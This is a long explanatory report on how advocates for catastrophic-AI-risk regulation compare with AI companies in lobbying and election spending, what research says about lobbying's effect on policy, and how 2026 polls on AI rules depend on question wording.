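# What advocates on catastrophic AI risk have besides money, and how far it has produced law

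## The advocates, their opponents and the two kinds of spending gap

Advocates on catastrophic AI risk are people and groups who want public rules against two dangers: the use of AI to kill on a mass scale, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, and the loss of human control over AI systems. Their proposals mainly cover frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the few companies that build those models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. These companies have long had far more money to spend on lobbying than the advocates. The advocates' other assets include polling majorities, famous scientists and sympathizers in both American parties, and since 2023 they have tried to turn these into law. Conversion, meaning the turning of an asset into a rule that somebody enforces, takes several steps, and many attempts stop partway.

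### What each side wants

The proposed and enacted laws are modest compared with the fears behind them, and mainly require disclosure. Two nonprofits, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, registered lobbyists in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee shortly before Republican legislators there introduced bills that the groups support. According to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026), all three bills would require AI companies to publish safety plans, and the Nebraska bill would also require a formal system for reducing risk. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires companies to report safety incidents as well. Some advocates want much more. The best-known open letter of 2023 asked for a pause in training the most powerful models.

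Much of the advocates' work in Washington is defensive. They oppose preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject, unless Congress replaces those laws with adequate safeguards.

The main group on the other side is Leading the Future, a political committee that launched in August 2025 and wants one federal law to preempt the states' AI rules. Most of its money comes from the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its case for preemption, as Gage (2026) summarizes it in *The AI factions*, is that regulation entrenches the dominant companies and helps China. Meta funds its own committees in Texas and California. Working at the same company doesn't mean sharing the same views, though. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear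 war as a global priority, while Brockman later funded the campaign against state rules.

Anthropic, which competes directly with OpenAI, funds a good part of the pro-regulation side. It gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a bipartisan nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, and another $20 million in late July. The group had raised more than $80 million before the second gift, as Axios reported in *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, so Anthropic is not its only large backer. Critics see self-interest. "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors," the former diplomat James Andrew Lewis told Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*. The charge is hard to test from outside, because a company could make the same gifts out of sincere concern or to gain an advantage.

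Anthropic's position also makes the spending totals harder to compare. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts political giving by AI developers, executives and investors, including Anthropic, at over $180 million before the midterms, but Gage counts Anthropic's money as AI safety spending. The "pro-safety" label also covers groups that Gage calls AI populists, such as Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which object more to who controls AI than to the technology running out of control.

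### What political money buys

Lobbying is paid contact with people who already hold office. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires clients and lobbying firms to file public reports on who lobbied, on what subjects and for how much. In *Feeling the Elephant*, the blogger cainhillier examines a report of a $60,000 payment from Microsoft to a Washington firm in late 2024. The firm's three lobbyists were all lawyers. One had worked for Democrats in Congress, another had spent eight years with the former Senate Republican leader Mitch McConnell, and the third came from the Justice Department.

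This kind of money buys relationships with people in an office and knowledge of how it works. It also buys staff time indirectly, because an aide who covers many subjects will often use a briefing, legal analysis or draft amendment that someone else has paid for. In cainhillier's view, big technology companies supply so much of this material that they dominate what reaches congressional staff.

Election money influences who holds office. It is spent mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Super PACs must name their donors, but nonprofits that run issue advertising need not. Leading the Future set up such a nonprofit, Build American AI, which planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising within months, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation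 agenda*.

The advertisements are aimed partly at politicians outside the race in which they run. Molly White, an independent researcher, told NPR she thought a major purpose was to warn other candidates against supporting stricter regulation, or against opposing it (*An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, Michigan Public). Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, that fear of such a warning was the reason to start giving to candidates open to regulation.

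### The lobbying gap and the election gap

*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O’Grady, 2026), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, is the widest count of AI lobbying. It counts lobbyists, using a search of federal filings for mentions of AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles. It found 3,570 who had reported such work at least once in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 1,332 in 2022. Many work for several clients, so counting each pairing of a lobbyist with a client gives a higher total of 6,110. Companies and their trade associations account for 82% of those pairings. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

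The 18% that isn't corporate covers unions, universities and all kinds of advocacy groups, so the catastrophic-risk groups can be only part of it. The corporate 82% includes lobbyists for Anthropic and for record companies that want protection from AI firms, so not all of it opposes regulation. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that the Recording Industry Association of America alone paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025.

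The dollar figures measure different things and cannot be added together. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) gives the fees that outside lobbying firms earned from AI-related work. Quarterly totals for single companies and trade groups appear in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026), *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog POGO, and two Axios reports of 2026, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* and *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*. Figures for the advocates are scarce. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund — Lobbying Spend* gives one for the lobbying arm of the nonprofit behind the extinction statement, but the site's automated check marked it unverifiable.

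| Who | Period | Federal lobbying | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clients of outside firms | Jan–Mar 2026 | over $53 million | AI-related fees, without in-house lobbyists | Oprysko |
| Meta | Jul–Sep 2026 | $5.9 million | All subjects | Gold |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | Jul–Sep 2026 | about $7.5 million | All subjects | POGO |
| Google | Apr–Jun 2026 | $3.57 million | All subjects | Axios |
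| Microsoft | Apr–Jun 2026 | $2.69 million | All subjects | Axios |
| Data Center Coalition | Jan–Mar 2026 | $420,000 | All subjects | Axios |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | All of 2025 | about $420,000 | In-house costs plus one firm's fees | Longterm Wiki |

None of the company totals isolates spending on AI. Meta's lobbyists spent the spring on children's online safety, privacy and energy as well as AI transparency, and the filings do not break down spending by subject. Some totals may also count money twice. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* points out that a client's own total should already include what it paid outside firms, so adding those firms' reports counts the same money again. POGO's figure may include this error. A 23% rise to $7.5 million implies about $6.1 million in the previous quarter, but the three companies' totals for that quarter in Stan (2026), *OpenAI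 and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, add up to $4.42 million. The Action Fund's $420,000 may count $110,000 twice for the same reason.

A correction of that size would not close the gap. Meta spends about as much on lobbying in a week as the Action Fund did in a year, and one data center trade group spent as much in a single quarter as the Action Fund did in that year.

In elections, by contrast, super PACs classed as pro-safety outspent the pro-industry network by $44.4 million to $27.9 million in the 2026 midterms, according to Gage's tally of federal records up to November 6. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO in October that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which is much truer of lobbying than of campaigns. A week earlier Curi had reported $48 million in election spending by safety groups and donors.

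### What the advocates have besides money

A polling majority can partly substitute for campaign advertising, since legislators can learn from either how a vote will look at home. The majority itself costs the advocates little, because people worry about AI without their help, but making legislators feel its pressure costs more. In Utah, Encode AI commissioned a poll on the bill it was backing and then used the results in a mass texting campaign. In Nebraska, it and the Secure AI Project together spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying between January and mid-March 2026, a considerable sum at state level. Such spending cannot easily buy salience, the weight voters give an issue compared with other issues. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll from October in which under 0.5% of voters put AI or data centers first when they could name any issue.

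Expert reputation takes the place of a research budget. When Geoffrey Hinton, a former Google researcher and a pioneer of the field, warns that humanity may be a passing phase, legislators and reporters listen without anyone paying for a study. Scientists like him spent their careers earning that trust, and they can lose it if their predictions fail or they come to look like campaigners.

Industry groups get a hearing in both parties partly by paying for it. Leading the Future had backed more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans by mid-October. The advocates hope that the issue itself will get them a hearing, and Republican sponsorship of bills in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee suggests that it sometimes does. To keep the support of both parties, they need bills narrow enough for each to accept, and often separate messengers. Public First Action has one PAC for Republicans, one for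 Democrats and a third for both. The advocates also have to withstand scrutiny of their associates. The Washington Examiner's article mostly listed the two nonprofits' left-leaning donors and staff.

Press coverage is free publicity, but editors choose the angle and drop the subject when something newer comes along. Getting their interest usually takes an event, a famous name or an alarming document.

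Allied groups such as teachers' unions have members in many districts, and some already employ lobbyists. They also bring their own disputes and their own demands, which compete for inclusion in the bill. Guardrails Alliance, which has support from two teachers' unions, campaigned against some Democrats as well as Republicans, and other Democrats complained that this could help elect people less inclined to regulate AI.

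Unlike the advocates' other assets, employees' leverage over their own companies can reduce the other side's funding. Greg Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, a result few lobbying budgets could have bought, and Curi attributes the decision partly to a revolt inside OpenAI. Employees who speak up take a personal risk, and their leverage presumably lasts only as long as the companies find them hard to replace. Some also give money. Guardrails Alliance, whose backers include tech workers, has raised $11.7 million.

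### From attention to an enforced rule

Conversion starts when public attention puts a subject on the agenda, meaning that someone who can schedule hearings or votes decides to spend time on it. For much of 2026, it was in doubt whether Congress would do even this. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry group, told NPR in June that the main fight so far had been over whether to spend much time on AI legislation at all.

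The next step is writing a bill, which is easy. Congress had at least 99 AI bills before it by October, according to POGO. Most bills fail to pass. A bill needs a committee's approval and then a majority in each chamber, and most legislation in the US Senate needs 60 of 100 votes, which in practice means votes from both parties. A governor or the president must then sign it. Enforcement comes last, and it requires an agency with staff and a penalty large enough to matter. A signed law can still fail at this stage, and Congress can preempt a state law.

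Each of these stages is a veto point, where a single committee, chamber or officeholder can stop a bill. Opponents of a new law have a status quo advantage because they need to win at only one stage, while its supporters must win at every one.

Companies have that advantage when advocates want a safety law, and advocates have it when companies want Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. In the summer of 2025 Republicans put a ten-year ban on such enforcement into their tax-and-spending bill, then took it out at the last minute after objections from Republican senators, as Bloomberg Government recounts in *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts*. Blocking the ban kept state laws enforceable but put no new duty on any company. It was also much easier than passing a federal safety law, so it is weak evidence that the same coalition could pass one.

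A voluntary promise avoids the veto points because it needs no vote. Companies can make one quickly, and officials can present it as action. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House renewed its commitment to a voluntary program under which frontier companies police themselves. Such a promise may change what companies do, especially while the public is watching. But a company that breaks it risks embarrassment rather than a legal penalty, and it can usually withdraw without asking anyone.

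## What research finds about lobbying money and policy outcomes

The gap in lobbying spending between AI companies and catastrophic-risk advocates matters only as far as lobbying money changes policy, and political scientists have had trouble showing that it does. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) followed 98 issues in Washington for four years and found that the side that spent more on lobbying won about half the time. Economists using other methods have since found effects that are small as percentages but large in dollars. These findings are compatible, but the first is a poor guide to AI because of the study's design.

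### How the study chose issues and built sides

Much of the earlier research studied famous fights or recorded votes, which leaves out the many proposals that die unnoticed. Nobody keeps a list of everything lobbyists work on, so Baumgartner and colleagues sampled issues by asking lobbyists. They drew organizations at random from the 1996 federal lobbying reports, in which 5,907 organizations had mentioned 49,518 issues, giving each a chance proportional to the number of issues it had mentioned. They then asked an in-house lobbyist at each one to describe the issue he or she had dealt with most recently, however dull. An organization with 100 issues was 100 times more likely to be drawn than an organization with one, but each of its issues had only a 1 in 100 chance of being the most recent, so every issue had the same chance of entering the sample. The issues ranged from permanent trade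 relations with China to limits on the sale of bear organs.

The researchers approached 173 lobbyists, and 98 agreed to talk. Some of the others said they preferred not to discuss an issue while it was pending, so the sample may underrepresent quiet deals in progress.

The researchers learned who else was active on each issue from these first interviews and later ones, 315 in all between 1999 and 2002. They grouped these people and organizations into "sides", each made up of everyone who wanted the same outcome, whether or not they worked together, and including officials as well as lobbyists. They counted 214 sides and 2,221 advocates, about 40% of whom worked in government.

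To measure resources, the researchers looked up each organization's lobbying spending, campaign contributions, hired and in-house lobbyists, former officials on the payroll, membership and finances. They put ten such measures on a common scale and averaged them for each side. They scored outcomes after two years and again after four, giving a side 2 if it got what it wanted, 1 if it got part of it and 0 if it got nothing. Defenders of an existing policy scored 2 if the policy stayed the same.

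These figures are totals for whole organizations, so a drug company's lobbying budget counts in full on every issue it lobbies on, even those it hardly cares about. Random error of this kind pulls a correlation toward zero, so the true relationship could be somewhat stronger than the one the researchers measured.

### Who won

After two years, policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues. After four years it still had not changed on 58, which is the source of the often-quoted 60% failure rate. Of the 40 changes, 27 were significant and 13 modest. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, concluded that patience helps, since policy had changed on ten more issues by the fourth year than by the second.

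The researchers found little relationship between a group's money and whether it got the outcome it wanted. *Does Money Buy Power?*, an earlier conference paper from the project by Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007), reported that business corporations spent an average of about $1 million on lobbying and citizens' groups about $177,000. But across individual groups, the correlations between resources and getting the desired outcome in the first two years ranged only from –.09 to +.08, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was –.02 for lobbying spending and –.03 for campaign contributions. Adding up the resources of everyone on a side raised these two figures to .04 and .05. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, so each of these correlations accounts for less than 1%. According to the synopsis of Baumgartner and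 colleagues' book, resources overall account for less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

A simpler test is how often the side with more of a given resource won. The project's published answers changed between the conference paper and the lecture slides, *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington* (Baumgartner 2008).

| Side with more of this resource | Won, in Leech and colleagues | Won, in Baumgartner |
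|---|---|---|
| Lobbying spending | 52% of 64 issues | 52% of 58 issues |
| Campaign contributions | 47% of 64 | 50% of 58 |
| Members | 53% of 64 | 50% of 58 |
| Former officials working as lobbyists | 55% of 40 | 63% of 35 |
| Committee leaders and senior agency officials as allies | 56% of 55 | 60% of 48 |
| Party leaders or the White House as allies | 45% of 31 | 78% of 23 |

The results for money barely changed, but those for powerful allies changed a great deal, partly because the slides leave out ties. The researchers must also have recoded some cases, because leaving out ties wouldn't change the number of wins, and 78% of 23 issues is 18 wins while 45% of 31 is 14. The later figure fits better with the rest of the book. Former officials are the only resource in the table that a company can hire and that seems to help, though 22 wins in 35 is not far from what chance might produce.

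Baumgartner and colleagues also estimated how a side's chances change with its advantage over its opponents, holding other factors constant. For defenders of the status quo, moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile of advantage raised the chance of success over two years from 76% to 94%. For sides seeking change, it raised the chance of at least a modest change from 17% to 32%, although this benefit had disappeared by the fourth year. Even though it was temporary, that near-doubling suggests that money matters.

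The administration's position mattered more than money. Defenders of existing policy kept it 88% of the time when the administration stayed out or took their side, and 29% when it pushed for change. For challengers, the chance of change fell from 24% to 6% when the administration opposed them. If the same pattern holds for AI, the White House's preference in 2026 for voluntary commitments is a larger obstacle to a federal safety law than the companies' lobbying budgets.

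### Banks against credit unions

Leech and colleagues illustrate the limits of money with a fight that American banks kept losing, over who could join credit unions. Credit unions are nonprofits that offer banking to people with something in common, such as an employer, and the banks wanted strict membership rules. When the dispute returned to Congress in 1999, the American Bankers Association had plenty of money and lobbyists, and contacts in every congressional district. The credit unions had a small-town image, which one banking lobbyist compared, with regret, to the Bailey Building and Loan in *It's a Wonderful Life*. They also had a federal regulator that existed mainly to keep their industry healthy.

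The bankers appealed to newspaper editorial boards, hoping at least to make the credit unions' tax exemption an issue, but failed because "no one wants to tax mom and pop". They won some court cases, but those rulings only sent the question back to Congress.

AI scientists can give advocates on catastrophic risk something like the credit unions' good reputation, but the advocates have no equivalent of the friendly regulator that worked for the credit unions inside the government. The credit unions were also an industry with millions of dollars of their own. Their case shows a popular and fairly well-organized side beating a rich one, but it is weaker evidence about what a few small nonprofits could do.

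### Why wealth and winning come apart

The researchers' main explanation is that rich and poor groups usually lobby on the same side. For example, drug companies and AIDS activists, normally opponents, lobbied together for money to buy medicines for uninsured patients. Each company put in $5,000 and each activist group $500. Every member of a side gets the same result, so a win would count equally for the activists and the companies. Across the whole sample, the correlation between a group's resources and those of its allies was never above .30.

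The mix of rich and poor groups on each side explains the weak correlations for single groups, but not why the side with more money in total did no better. That result also depends on the two sides being fairly evenly matched, which they usually were. Baumgartner and colleagues found a correlation of about .4 between the resources of opposing sides. Powerful groups attract powerful opponents, and both spend most where the outcome is in doubt. A simple correlation can therefore hide the effect of lobbying money, just as it would make medicine look useless because the sickest patients often receive the most care.

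Their other explanation is that existing policy already contains the advantages of the past. Lobbyists rarely write on a blank page. Banks did well out of the American student loan system because they had won earlier rounds, and there was no particular reason why the next small adjustment should favor them again. Baumgartner puts this as a pair of equations:

Policy = Power + E

Change in policy = Change in power + E

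Over a few years the balance of power hardly changes, so changes in policy should come mostly from chance events and look almost random, even if power completely determined the original policy. A researcher who studies only the changes will therefore find no link between money and success.

The status quo also survives for reasons that have little to do with wealth. In 2000, nearly 100 business and consumer groups backed the repeal of a 3% telephone tax that dated from the Spanish-American War. Nobody organized against repeal, and the House passed it with two votes against. Senate leaders had other priorities. An attempt to attach the repeal to a spending bill failed when the president vetoed that bill for other reasons, and by the next Congress the budget surplus that would have paid for the repeal was gone. More than 40% of the sides in the study complained of this kind of inattention.

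Defenders of existing policy can often succeed just by raising doubts about the cost or side effects of a change, and the officials who control the agenda may have written the existing policy. Challengers also obstruct one another, as on the 22 of the 98 issues where rival sides wanted different changes. Advocates on catastrophic AI risk are similarly divided, with some wanting a pause and others wanting disclosure rules.

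*Why Do Protest, Lobbying, and Other Forms of Advocacy Often Fail*, a research synthesis by the sociologist Paul Burstein, concludes that the status quo probably doesn't account for the weak findings. Burstein puts more weight on poor measurement, on whether researchers take public opinion into account, and on how little advocacy there is to measure on many issues.

### AI as a lopsided issue

For most of the period since 2023, frontier AI has differed from the typical issue in the sample. The companies' lobbying budgets were far larger than the advocates', and few rich organizations wanted binding rules on catastrophic risk.

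That has started to change. Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action put a rich company on the same side as small nonprofits on some questions. Record companies and unions also have money, but the study's definition puts them on the advocates' side only when they want the same outcome. Payment to songwriters for training data is a different outcome from a safety plan. The explanation that sides include both rich and poor groups therefore fits some AI fights in 2026 but fits the earlier safety bills poorly.

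A better comparison uses the issues on which one side had a large advantage in resources, though the sample had only 19 of them. Defenders of the status quo won six of the seven issues on which they had the advantage, and policy changed on five of the twelve on which challengers had it. The result for challengers doesn't support Baumgartner and colleagues' conclusion that the wealthy side tends to win when resources are unbalanced. Policy changed on 42% of the issues on which challengers were much richer, which is hardly different from the 40% (32 of 80) for all the issues on which they compared the two sides' resources.

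Rich defenders won more often than defenders overall, who won 60% of the time, but with only seven cases this could be luck. If the chance of winning each case were 60%, defenders would win at least six of the seven about one time in six.

These numbers are small, but they suggest that money would help the companies more in stopping a safety bill than in passing a federal ban on state AI laws, where the companies are the ones trying to change existing policy.

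The explanation from past advantage also works differently for a new technology. Existing law could not reflect decades of lobbying over frontier models, because there had been none. Companies began with few specific rules because the technology was new, so they got the status quo advantage without having to pay for it. Baumgartner also assumes in his equations that the balance of power stays constant over short periods, but in AI it was changing. The number of federal lobbyists reporting AI work more than doubled between 2022 and 2025. With such rapid change, it no longer follows from his argument that money and policy change will be unrelated.

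### Studies that find an effect

The strongest evidence that money buys access comes from a field experiment that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016. A political group asked congressional offices for meetings with local members who had donated to campaigns. It told a random selection of the offices that the visitors were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew about the donations. Because the offices were chosen at random, the difference can't be due to donors choosing friendly politicians. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed policy.

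Amy McKay's *Buying Policy?* (2012) found little direct relationship between lobbyists' resources and their success. Money was associated with certain tactics and traits, some of which were associated with winning. Any effect of money would then be indirect and easy to miss.

The most useful study of lobbying's effects on legislation itself is *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2015), by the economist Karam Kang. She collected every energy policy proposed in ordinary legislation in Congress in 2007 and 2008. She used software to match similar text and track separate provisions instead of whole bills, because a provision can become law even if its original bill fails. For instance, a tax credit for solar power was in an energy bill that failed, but it became law as part of the financial bailout. Kang identified 538 policies, of which 45 became law.

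Lobbying reports don't show how much a company spent on each policy. Kang therefore modeled lobbying as a contest among four industry coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables), each of which spends until another dollar would return only a dollar. She then estimated what the money achieved from the coalitions' total spending and which policies were enacted. Lobbying changed the average policy's chance of enactment by only 0.05 percentage points, partly because opposing efforts canceled out about a fifth of the direct effect. The estimated returns on the spending still averaged 137% to 152%. Those figures assume that the companies were spending sensibly.

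Research on the Waxman–Markey bill, the main attempt to pass a national climate law in 2009 and 2010, found a much larger effect. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports that lobbying cut the bill's chances from 55% to 42%. According to emLab, a research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, firms that expected to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than firms that expected to gain. Kang's average covers hundreds of minor provisions that were never likely to pass, while Waxman–Markey was one enormous bill with close to an even chance, which helps explain the difference between the results. A serious federal AI law would probably look more like Waxman–Markey.

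*Informational lobbying theory and effectiveness*, a literature review on the Effective Altruism Forum, also finds that opponents probably have an advantage. It gives 70% confidence to the claim that a dollar spent against a proposal achieves more than a dollar spent for it, and 65% to the claim that lobbying works better on issues the public isn't following, known as quiet politics.

Opposition also mattered in the original 98 issues. *Assessing Business Advantage in Washington Lobbying* (Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues, 2015) re-examined how business did on them against different kinds of opponent. When nobody opposed a business group, it got what it wanted 89% of the time after four years. Citizens' groups gained much less from being unopposed. Good Authority, a political science site, contrasts companies that won funding for Army helicopters with groups that sought changes to criminal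 justice. Neither faced organized opposition, but the Army already used and needed the helicopters, while the criminal justice groups lacked the support to advance their proposals.

Researchers still disagree about how much lobbying affects policy. *How Lobbying Matters* holds that better data and causal methods have, within the past decade, closed the gap between public suspicion of lobbying and the academic evidence. *Policy Consequences of Revolving-Door Lobbying*, an article on former officials who become lobbyists, is more cautious and calls the effects of lobbying "far less clear than is often assumed". *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* points out a basic difficulty in studying the question, which is that scholars seldom have a record of which groups supported or opposed each bill.

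In *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues return to the 98 issues Baumgartner's team studied earlier. They ask whether the winners are still winning and whether business has gained ground on citizens' groups. They had not published answers by December 2026.

### What a one-point change is worth

Kang's estimates show how lobbying can pay well and still leave almost no trace in a count of wins and losses. She calculates that one coalition, lobbying alone, would need to spend at least $3 million to move a policy's chance of enactment by 1.2 percentage points. She puts the average value of a policy to a coalition at more than $500 million. The expected gain is the change in probability multiplied by the value:

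0.012 × $500 million = $6 million

If $3 million of lobbying shifts a policy's chance of passing by 1.2 percentage points, it returns $6 million on average when $500 million is at stake, even though the policy will almost certainly fail either way. The spending breaks even when $250 million is at stake. If lobbying works about as well on AI as it did on energy, the same $3 million would be worth an average of $60 million, or 20 times the amount spent, to an AI company that expects a proposed rule to cost it $5 billion.

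About 8.4% of the policies Kang studied became law. A researcher simply comparing outcomes would need roughly 9,000 policies with the extra lobbying and 9,000 without it to tell a success rate of 8.4% from one of 9.6%. Baumgartner and colleagues studied 98 issues. Their weak correlations are good evidence that the richest side can't usually buy the result it wants, but they don't rule out an effect large enough to make lobbying an excellent investment.

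A nonprofit that spends $3 million and raises the bill's chances by 1.2 points may produce a very large benefit, but that benefit goes to the public, and the nonprofit has to ask donors for the next $3 million. A company can fund its lobbying out of the profits it protects. This difference would keep the lobbying gap open even if both sides were equally skilled and cared equally about the outcome.

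### Issues that never come up

All of these studies begin with proposals that somebody was already pursuing, so they miss any proposal that money kept from being made. Kang (2015) raised this limit in a summary of her own research, noting that the mere presence of well-equipped interest groups in Washington might keep some policies off the congressional agenda. Studies of successful laws similarly miss changes that were blocked. Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014), which relied on historians' judgments of major policy changes, concedes that business's main advantage may be in preventing change altogether.

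Baumgartner and colleagues compared the issues in their sample with Gallup polls on the most important problem facing the country, to see which public concerns were missing. The public named crime and the economy near the top, but lobbyists were more often working on transportation, banking and telecommunications. Almost nobody was lobbying to raise the minimum wage or expand benefits for the unemployed. The organizations whose lobbyists had named the issues were also richer than the others active on them, so the researchers concluded that wealthy interests have a distinct advantage in setting the lobbying agenda, even though they often lose.

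Their sample also leaned toward Congress. A 2010 review for the Cato Institute suggested that interest groups may have more power in administrative agencies, where disputes might not attract such broad coalitions. For AI, that would matter most after a law passes and an agency has to decide what counts as an adequate safety plan.

Money can affect how hard members of Congress work for a bill without changing their votes. One lobbyist told the researchers about a close ally in Congress who voted for the lobbyist's side on a bill but refused to press colleagues to do the same. The ally was trying to raise money from business, especially high-tech companies, and the lobbyist's issue "was sacrificed for his bigger agenda". This legislator would appear in the study's data as a supporter.

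Most AI bills need the same kind of effort from a chair willing to schedule them and a sponsor willing to call in favors for them. Of the 538 energy policies Kang studied, 387 never got out of committee. A legislator who lets a bill die there avoids a vote that anyone could later compare with a list of donors.

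## Polling majorities for AI regulation and how far opinion moves policy

Legislators risk little by letting an AI bill die in committee unless voters want the bill and care enough to punish them for it. In 2026 polls, large majorities of Americans wanted rules for advanced AI, but very few put the subject ahead of prices, corruption or immigration. Political scientists disagree about how much such majorities affect policy. Their evidence suggests that majority support improves a bill's chances, especially when the public is paying attention, but that even very popular proposals fail more often than they pass.

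### What Americans want

The most detailed poll of the year on frontier AI is *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors stronger regulation. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11. Of these, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", while 6% disagreed. Support was similar among Republicans (83%) and Democrats (88%). The poll also found that 84% agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should address it, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it.

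The institute designed and ran the survey itself and names no outside funder. It recruited people from online panels that anyone can join, then weighted the answers to match the population on gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote. It gives a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for a simple random sample of the same size, so the survey carries about as much information as a random sample of 545 people. The margin covers only chance error, and people who join survey panels may think differently about technology from people who don't. As a check, the institute paid the polling company YouGov to repeat some of its questions in 2023, and the results were close. But YouGov also recruits from a panel that people choose to join, so the check could miss a bias common to both.

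Other pollsters find at least as much anxiety about AI. In July, Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reported that 63% of voters were more concerned than excited about AI and 14% were more excited than concerned. The institute's figures were 56% and 18%. In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, asked roughly 3,100 adults to choose between rules and faster development. Four in five wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, and 9% preferred faster development even if that meant fewer rules.

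Much of the other well-known polling of 2026 covers different questions. Gallup found in May that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). The Associated Press and the research organization NORC, which pay for a regular joint poll (AP-NORC, 2026), also conducted one with the University of Chicago's energy institute. It found growing worry about AI's effect on the environment, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). The Pew Research Center (2026), whose main funder is The Pew Charitable Trusts, surveyed views of Congress and of issues in the midterms, including the economy. It questioned 3,554 people between July 6 and 12, according to its *American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey* (2026).

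Many Americans don't trust either party to handle AI and data centers, according to *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, a report for the pollster Navigator Research (Boudreau, 2026). So a voter who wants AI rules often has no obvious party to reward for them.

### How the answers change with the question

The 86% comes from the weakest kind of question in the institute's survey. Some people will agree with almost any reasonable statement an interviewer puts to them, and this one mentioned no drawbacks or alternatives. It also did not define "off switch". The institute lists several possibilities, from controls on access to computer chips to cutting a data center's power, and a voter who likes the general idea might object to some of them.

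The survey also asked about stopping the development of more powerful AI in three ways, with very different results.

| Proposal | What else people could choose | Support |
|---|---|---|
| No AI smarter than humans until companies can show control | Disagree | 82% |
| No AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe | No regulation | 63% |
| No AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |

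The first proposal is narrower than the ban described in the other two, which may explain some of its popularity. Support for the ban fell by 42 points when the alternative changed. Most of the people who chose it over no regulation evidently wanted some rules, and the ban was the only option that included any.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) reports a CNBC poll in which nearly 55% of supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% favored a pause. In the institute's survey, 83% of Republicans agreed that companies should hold off on smarter-than-human AI until they could control it. The comparison is rough because MAGA supporters are only some of the Republicans and the questions differ, but advocates who want a pause should not assume that all of the 83% support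 one.

Support for safety standards holds up much better. The AI Policy Institute tested federal oversight in eight ways, and between 59% and 78% of voters chose it. The institute concedes in its web summary that "the size of the oversight majority depends on the question." The 78% came from an easy choice, in which the alternative to mandatory standards against bioweapons and loss of control was no regulation at all, with users responsible for any illegal activity. When asked whether government review of the most capable models should be required or voluntary, 65% chose required and 22% voluntary. This question is closer to the real dispute in Washington, where the White House has preferred voluntary commitments, so 65% is a better guide than 86% to how many voters side with the advocates.

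Even these questions summarize the opposing case in only a sentence or so, while an industry campaign could spend months telling voters that a bill would raise prices or help China. Background checks for gun buyers show how much support can shrink. National polls have long found more than 80% in favor, yet in 2016 Maine's voters rejected a ballot measure to extend the checks to most private sales, and Nevada's voters approved a similar one by less than one percentage point.

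The AI Policy Institute's result on state laws is also less favorable to the advocates than it looks. Only 16% of voters would bar states from regulating AI, and the institute emphasizes that 70% would let states keep some authority. But that 70% combines 50% who would let states regulate only until Congress passes a law with 20% who would let them set their own rules indefinitely. Together, the 50% and the 16% make 66% who might accept a federal law that replaced the states' rules, which is what Leading the Future says it wants. The poll is good evidence that voters dislike preempting state laws without a federal replacement, but it doesn't show that they would object to an exclusive federal law, even a fairly weak one.

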